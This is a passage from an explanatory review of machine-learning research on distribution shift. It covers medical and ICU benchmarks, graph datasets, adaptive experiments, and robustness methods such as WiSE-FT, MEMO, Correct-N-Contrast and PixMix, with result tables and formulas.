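| India | 70% | 55.4% | 65.3% | 93.0% |

Without referrals, every model did better on the Indian images than on the American ones. Nearly all met the British National Health Service's minimum standard for such systems, which only the MC dropout models did on the American images. A hospital that looked only at these scores would have concluded that the models were safe to use in India.

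The failure became clear when the least certain cases were set aside for doctors. Among the 30% of Indian cases that the ordinary network was surest about, it could barely tell diseased eyes from healthy ones. Its accuracy fell only slightly, from 86.2% to 85.4%, but doctors would have examined 70% of the patients without making the remaining diagnoses any safer. Mean-field variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each of the network's weights, was one of the few methods whose uncertainty was still useful in India, but a developer would have rejected it based on the American images, where it was among the weakest.

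### Predicting deaths in intensive care

*BEDS-Bench* (Avati, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2021) used electronic patient records, which researchers had studied much less than images. It combined intensive care records of adults and newborns at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in the United States with records from a children's hospital in Zhejiang, China. Merging them was laborious because the hospitals used different codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests, and much of the data had no counterpart in the other set.

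Seven algorithms used the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in the hospital and whether the stay would last more than three or seven further days. Avati and colleagues then split the patients by sex, by age, and into adults, children and newborns, trained on one group and tested on the others. These are some of the AUC scores for predicting deaths:

| Trained on | Tested on | Logistic regression | Random forest | Recurrent network |
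|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Men | 76.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Men | Women | 78.1% | 82.3% | 80.9% |
| Ages 15–50 | Ages 15–50 | 76.7% | 78.4% | 77.5% |
| Ages 15–50 | Over 80 | 61.1% | 62.3% | 66.7% |
| Adults | Adults | 70.6% | 73.6% | 78.4% |
| Adults | Children in China | 45.9% | 56.7% | 38.1% |
| Adults | Newborns | 93.5% | 65.0% | 39.4% |

Age made a large difference and sex almost none. No algorithm was best throughout, including those designed to handle unfamiliar data. The predicted probabilities also became less reliable with patients' age. For logistic regression trained on patients up to 50, the average gap between predicted and actual death rates was 12.2 percentage points in that age group and 25.5 points among those over 80.

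Avati and colleagues concede that some of their splits are extreme, such as applying a model trained on American adults to children in China, which nobody would seriously do in practice. They argue that even then, a safe model should do no worse than guessing, but several models did worse. The age splits are more realistic, because the population around a hospital can grow older.

Avati and colleagues also disagreed with earlier researchers, who had counted it as a failure if a model trained on men was as confident in its predictions for women as for men. They argued that a model should be less confident about unfamiliar patients only if its predictions for them are worse, and the predictions for women were not.

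### Graphs

A graph consists of points and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule or the members of a social network and their connections. Another spotlight paper, *A Closer Look at Distribution Shifts and Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Ding, Kong and colleagues, 2021), presented eight graph datasets with different shifts. Most domain generalization algorithms failed on them, much as the domain-invariant methods had failed on molecules in WILDS. The best results usually came from combining a powerful network with data augmentation. Sagawa and colleagues had skipped augmentation for molecules because the techniques were immature, so they may have missed some gains.

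Five years after the workshop, the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) reports that distribution shift still came up in nearly every application it covers. Graphs can change in size, structure, features or the balance of labels, and any of these changes can make a model fail. The survey describes large-scale pre-training on varied graphs as a possible way to make models more robust.

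### Experiments that adapt as they run

The remaining spotlight, *On Adaptivity and Confounding in Contextual Bandit Experiments*, dealt with shifts that occur during an experiment. Qin and Russo (2022), in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, later illustrated the problem with a music app that compares several designs of its home page over a week. A conventional trial shows each design to a fixed share of users. A bandit algorithm shows more users the design that is doing best so far, which spares users bad designs but can mislead the company. A design that happens to get most of its users on Friday evening, when people are keener to listen to music, will look better than it is.

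Qin and Russo's solution, deconfounded Thompson sampling, estimates how each design would perform in each context, such as each day of the week. It then averages over the mix of contexts in the whole population. If $I^*$ is the best design for that population and $H_t$ is everything observed so far, the algorithm shows user $t$ design $i$ with probability

$$P(I_t = i \mid H_t) = P(I^* = i \mid H_t)$$

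For example, if a design has a 30% chance of being the best overall, given the data so far, the next user sees it with 30% probability, whatever day it is.

In a simulated week with 100 users a day, the algorithm and a conventional trial both found a nearly optimal design, but the algorithm showed bad designs to fewer users. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which ignores the day, didn't gather enough information to choose well. The new algorithm assumes that the recorded contexts account for the changes in behavior and that the company knows the population's mix of contexts. The second assumption is easy to meet for an app with records of last month's users.

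### Is average performance the right test?

Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, questioned the assumption behind most of this work that a model can be judged by how often it is wrong on a new dataset. This average treats all examples and all errors alike, so a self-driving car's failure to detect a pedestrian counts the same as its failure to detect a can on the road. A model with 99% accuracy may still have a severe weakness in the other 1% of cases.

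Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommended borrowing from software engineering, where testers write separate tests for situations in which a program might break. For a driving system, one test might cover stop signs with cyclists in front of them, and the developers would decide in advance how serious a failure would be. The researchers also wanted testing to begin when developers set a project's goals, and wanted developers to publish which tests a model had passed and failed.

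The paper presents an argument without experiments, and its recommendations are broad, but it identifies a limit of WILDS. Worst-region accuracy shows when a model performs badly in one part of the world, but within a region it treats mistaking a hospital for a school the same as mistaking one kind of field for another. Tests for particular situations are also limited, because someone has to think of the situation first. Few people would have thought to check whether a model's confidence was still meaningful on Indian eye scans that it diagnosed better than American ones.

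*Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) applies differential testing, a software-testing method in which a tester runs two versions of a system on the same input and looks for disagreements, to medical models. The model, the medical image and the rule for turning outputs into predictions stay the same. Only the computing setup changes, from one central system to several connected ones, so any difference in the diagnosis must come from the setup rather than from a shift in the data.

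## Which methods papers drew the most attention, and how have they fared since?

The workshop's best-known methods papers were all posters in the NeurIPS listing, not spotlights. Five of them appeared at main conferences within a year. WiSE-FT, which fine-tunes a model without losing robustness, and PixMix, which mixes training images with fractals, appeared at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. A method for estimating accuracy without labels appeared at ICLR, Correct-N-Contrast at ICML, and MEMO, which adapts a model to one input at a time, at NeurIPS. Acceptance is only a rough measure of attention, since less well-known papers from the workshop were accepted too.

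### Averaging a model with its fine-tuned version

CLIP is an image model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web. It can classify a picture zero-shot, meaning with no training on the task, by picking the caption that fits best, such as "a photo of a lemon" or "a photo of an orange". On ImageNet, a standard dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, fine-tuning CLIP's final layer raised accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4% but lowered average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet from 73.3% to 71.8%. These versions include sketches, paintings and sculptures, and photographs of objects in unusual scenes.

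Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a simple remedy. The developer fine-tunes the model as usual and then averages its weights with those of the zero-shot model:

$$w = (1-a)\,w_{zero\text{-}shot} + a\,w_{fine\text{-}tuned}$$

For example, if fine-tuning changes a weight from 0.2 to 0.6, the averaged model has a weight of 0.4 when $a = 0.5$ and 0.3 when $a = 0.25$. The result is a single network of the original size, so it takes no more compute to run.

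The table shows accuracy with $a = 0.5$. The figures come from the expanded version of June 2022, the year Wortsman and colleagues published the work at CVPR. They reran the earlier CLIP experiments themselves and got slightly different results from those above.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Final layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
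| Final layer fine-tuned, then averaged | 83.7% | 75.9% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| All layers fine-tuned, then averaged | 86.8% | 76.9% |

When fine-tuning changed all the layers, the averaged model beat both of its parents on both measures.

### Effective robustness

A model can do better under a shift simply because it is a better model in general. Among models trained only on ImageNet, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs is a good predictor of accuracy on the shifted versions. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy beyond what this trend predicts:

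$$\rho(f) = Acc_{shift}(f) - \beta(Acc_{ref}(f))$$

Here $Acc_{ref}(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and $\beta$ converts it into the accuracy the trend predicts under the shift. Suppose models that score 80% on ImageNet usually score 55% on sketches, and models that score 85% usually score 60%. A model that scores 80% on ImageNet and 63% on sketches then has an effective robustness of 8 points, while one that scores 85% and 60% has none, even though it recognizes more sketches than most models do.

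In earlier tests, no training algorithm consistently produced much effective robustness on these five shifts. Zero-shot CLIP was the first model to have it, so losing it in fine-tuning was a serious problem.

### Satellite and wildlife images

Wortsman and colleagues also tested the method on two WILDS datasets. On satellite images, averaging raised accuracy in the worst region from 46.0% to 49.5%. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, it raised macro F1 from 39.9 to 46.1. The zero-shot model alone scored only 23.8% and 15.5 on these tasks, so averaging in even a poor zero-shot model can improve a fine-tuned one.

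Much of the progress on these datasets came from CLIP. The best method in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison had reached 37.8% on the satellite images, while CLIP reached 46.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. The networks differ in size and training data, so the gap is weak evidence about the methods, but it suggests that a better starting model can matter more than a special algorithm.

### Why averaging works

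WiSE-FT fine-tunes a zero-shot model, and the networks on the straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights remain accurate. Other researchers had seen the same thing in pairs of networks that shared part of their training. Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces an inaccurate network, and if the two started from different random weights, the average does no better than guessing. Wortsman and colleagues did not explain why the networks on the line in WiSE-FT remain accurate.

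The explanation is simpler when fine-tuning changes only the final layer, because averaging that layer's weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose the zero-shot model correctly favors lemon over orange for a sketch by a margin of 4, and the fine-tuned model wrongly favors orange by a margin of 1. The average still favors lemon, by 1.5. On an ordinary photograph, the fine-tuned model might be right by a large margin and the zero-shot model wrong by a small one. Averaging helps if each model has larger margins on the kind of data it handles better, which Wortsman and colleagues found was generally true.

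Averaging also makes the choice of fine-tuning settings less important. In one experiment, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart but accuracies under shift up to 8 points apart. A developer who looked only at ImageNet scores could easily have chosen the rate that did worse under shift.

### The limits of weight averaging

The method requires a model that can already do the task to some extent without fine-tuning, and Wortsman and colleagues tested it only on image classification. They recommended $a = 0.5$ as a default but had no way to find the best value for a particular target. With ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP, the default raised average accuracy under shift from 75.0% to 78.4% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 88.2% to 86.3%. A better value of $a$ avoided this loss, but they chose it using test results, which a developer would not have for a new target.

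The NeurIPS listing includes two more posters on the same trade-off, by Kumar and colleagues and by Hewitt and colleagues. Both groups combined the models' outputs instead of their weights, and Hewitt's group did so for models that generate text. Combining outputs can also preserve robustness, but it requires running two models for every prediction.

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, found a case in which weight averaging hardly helps. They worried that fine-tuning teaches a model to rely on backgrounds. If every red admiral butterfly in the training data sits on a flower, the model may learn to look for flowers. Their method covers parts of each image, such as the butterfly, with pieces of other images, and trains the model to represent the altered images as the original CLIP does. This gave better average accuracy under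 shift than earlier methods, including WiSE-FT, and averaging the resulting model's weights with those of zero-shot CLIP brought almost no further gain. One plausible reason is that averaging mainly repairs damage from ordinary fine-tuning, and this method does less damage.

Language model developers have also adopted weight averaging. Meta averaged models from different training runs to make Llama 3 in 2024, and Cohere merged several specialist models to make Command A in 2025. Both companies combined fine-tuned models with one another rather than with the original model, so their success supports WiSE-FT only indirectly.

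### Adapting to a single image

WiSE-FT requires access to training data for the task. Someone who has only a finished model and a picture to classify could use MEMO, which Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, presented at the workshop under an earlier title. It adapts the model separately to each input:

1. Make several altered copies of the image, for example by rotating it or changing its colors.
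2. Run the model on each copy and average the predicted probabilities.
3. Adjust all the model's weights by one small step that makes this average prediction more certain.
4. Classify the original image with the adjusted model, then restore the old weights before the next image.

The measure of uncertainty in the third step is entropy, where $\bar p(y)$ is the average probability of label $y$:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_y \bar p(y)\,\log \bar p(y)$$

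Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to leopard for one copy and a 90% probability to cheetah for another. The average is 50% for each animal, which has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two labels. If the model assigns 90% to leopard for both copies, the entropy is only 0.47 bits. Minimizing the entropy of the average therefore pushes the model's predictions to be both confident and consistent. Minimizing the entropy of each prediction separately would not, because confident predictions can still disagree across copies.

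MEMO reduced the error of an already fairly robust vision model on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects from 52.3% to 43.8%. Averaging the predictions over altered copies without adjusting the model reduced it only to 49.0%, so the adjustment helped. On photographs chosen because they are hard to classify, averaging alone did slightly better, with an error of 68.9% compared with 69.8% for MEMO.

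Zhang and colleagues also compared MEMO with Tent, which adapts to batches of test images. Tent did better when all the images in a batch had the same kind of corruption, at least with an older type of network. On the hard photographs, which have nothing like this in common, Tent raised the robust vision model's error from 73.9% to 82.1%.

MEMO is slow. With 64 altered copies, it took almost a second per image, about 39 times as long as a simpler adjustment to the network's normalization layers. Using four copies reduced the time to a tenth of a second. A more serious problem arose when Zhang and colleagues let the model keep its adjustments from one image to the next. The model tended to collapse, giving every image the same label with complete confidence. Doing so scores perfectly on MEMO's measure, which doesn't use the correct labels. Even when the model doesn't collapse, MEMO can make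 a wrong prediction more confident, which could be dangerous in a clinic that sends only uncertain cases to a doctor.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer who has made a model more robust still needs to know whether it is accurate enough on the target data. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate that accuracy from labeled source data and unlabeled target data, to avoid the cost of labeling the target data.

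They first proved that no method can do this for every kind of shift. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a disease. A shadow appears on the scans of 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, and the model diagnoses the disease whenever it finds a shadow. It is right about 80% of patients. At a second hospital, only 36% of scans show a shadow, compared with 60% at the first. There are at least two possible explanations:

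- Under covariate shift, a shadow is as strong a sign of disease as before, and the model's accuracy is 83%.
- Under label shift, the disease is rarer but looks the same in those who have it. Only 10% of patients are ill, and the model's accuracy is 72%.

The unlabeled scans are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from them which figure is right. Garg and colleagues showed that the accuracy of an arbitrary model can be known only if the assumptions about the shift allow just one relation between inputs and labels in the target. Every practical method therefore relies on some assumption, even if its designers never state it.

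Their own method, average thresholded confidence, uses the model's confidence in its predictions. The developer chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the model's accuracy on them. If the model classifies 900 of 1,000 labeled scans correctly, the threshold is the confidence level that 900 of those scans exceed. If 780 of 1,000 unlabeled scans from the new hospital exceed the same level, the estimated accuracy there is 78%.

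The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. One rival method estimates accuracy as the model's average confidence. The other trains two models and estimates error as the rate at which they disagree. All the confidence scores were first calibrated on source data.

| Target data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
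| Natural shifts from ImageNet | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images (WILDS) | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews (WILDS) | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Animals, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Errors of one to three points are small enough to be useful, but the large errors on new subgroups are a serious weakness. New subgroups, such as dog breeds missing from the training data, are a common reason to worry about a model, and an estimate that is wrong by 18 points would be little help in deciding whether to use it. Garg and colleagues had no way to recognize such cases from the unlabeled data alone. Their method also estimates only overall accuracy, so it can't show which patients have the wrong diagnosis.

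### Removing a misleading cue

Garg and colleagues proved that their method works in a simple case where a misleading cue becomes more or less common. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) aims to stop models from relying on such cues. For example, if 90% of cows in the training photographs stand on grass and 90% of camels on sand, a model can label most of the photographs correctly from the ground alone. It will then mistake cows on sand for camels.

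Developers can address this by labeling the background of every training photograph and giving more weight to the group with the highest loss. But these labels are expensive, and a developer may not know which cue is misleading. Correct-N-Contrast infers the cue from the mistakes of an ordinary model.

In its first stage, the developer trains a model in the standard way, taking care that it doesn't memorize the training data. If this model relies on the background, it will label most animals on grass as cows and most animals on sand as camels, so its predictions indicate the background. In the second stage, the developer trains a new model to classify the animals and also to compare them. The new model learns to represent a cow on grass similarly to a cow that the first model labeled a camel, which is probably on sand. It also learns to represent the cow on grass differently from a camel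 that the first model labeled a cow, which is probably on grass too. The background doesn't help with either comparison, so the new model has to learn what cows look like.

Zhang and colleagues supported this approach with a theorem. For each class, with high probability,

$$L_{worst} - L_{average} \le c_1 D + \frac{c_2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where the left side is the gap between the loss on the worst group and the average loss, $D$ is the largest average distance between two groups' representations, and $n$ is the size of the smallest group. The constants depend on the model, the loss and the required probability. Bringing cows on grass and cows on sand closer together reduces $D$, and so limits how much worse the model can do on one group than on the whole class. The guarantee is weak if there are only a few cows on sand.

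They tested the method on three real or partly real datasets: birds on land and water backgrounds, hair color in celebrity photographs, and toxic online comments from WILDS. Just Train Twice, a rival method, gives extra weight to examples that a standard model gets wrong. Group DRO uses group labels to minimize the loss on the worst group. The table lists worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

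| Method | Birds | Hair color | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.6% / 97.3% | 47.7% / 94.9% | 58.6% / 92.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 83.8% / 89.3% | 81.5% / 88.1% | 69.3% / 91.1% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 88.5% / 90.9% | 88.8% / 89.9% | 68.9% / 81.7% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 89.9% / 92.0% | 88.9% / 93.9% | 69.8% / 89.0% |

On the two image datasets, Correct-N-Contrast came very close to the method that uses group labels. Its results on comments were disappointing, since Just Train Twice did about as well on the worst group and had an average accuracy more than nine points higher.

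The method also depends on how well the first model predicts the misleading cue. Zhang and colleagues tested this with colored digits, starting with perfect information about the color. When they replaced this information at random for 10% of the images, the method's worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% to 61.3%. The accuracy of Just Train Twice fell further, from 78.4% to 53.8%. The digits may exaggerate the problem, because the method still worked well on the celebrity photographs, where the first model predicted the cue with only 84.0% accuracy.

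### Mixing training images with fractals

Methods that make a model more accurate on corrupted images can make it worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. In *PixMix*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) looked for a form of data augmentation that would improve five measures of safety together.

PixMix combines training images with structurally complex pictures. The researchers collected 14,230 fractals from an art website and 4,700 feature visualizations, which are images designed to strongly activate a particular part of a neural network. The method first applies an ordinary alteration, such as a rotation, to some training images chosen at random. It then mixes each training image up to four times, each time with either one of the complex pictures or an altered copy of the image itself, by adding or multiplying the pixel values. The mixed image keeps the original training image's label.

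The table gives results on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. AugMix is an earlier method that mixes altered copies of the same image. Lower figures are better in every row except the last.

| Measure | Standard | AugMix | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on corrupted images, such as blurred ones | 50.0% | 35.4% | 30.5% |
| How often predictions change as an image gradually changes | 10.7% | 6.5% | 5.7% |
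| Error on images altered to fool the model | 96.8% | 95.6% | 92.9% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 31.2% | 18.8% | 8.1% |
| Ability to detect unfamiliar images (guessing gives 50%) | 77.7% | 84.9% | 89.3% |

PixMix improved all five measures, and the better match between confidence and accuracy is especially impressive. But these gains did not make the model safe, because it still misclassified about 93% of the images altered to fool it. On ImageNet, such images reduced the accuracy of every method tested to zero.

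The fractals probably contributed less than the paper's subtitle, "Dreamlike Pictures Comprehensively Improve Safety Measures", suggests. When Hendrycks and colleagues mixed in ordinary photographs from the web instead, the error on corrupted images was 34.5%. Most of the improvement over standard training therefore came from the mixing procedure, and the choice of pictures reduced the error by a further four points.

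PixMix's gains were also much larger on artificial shifts than on the most natural shift tested. On ImageNet, it reduced the error on one set of artificially corrupted images from 61.0% to 44.3%, but reduced the error on paintings, cartoons and other renditions only from 63.8% to 60.1%.
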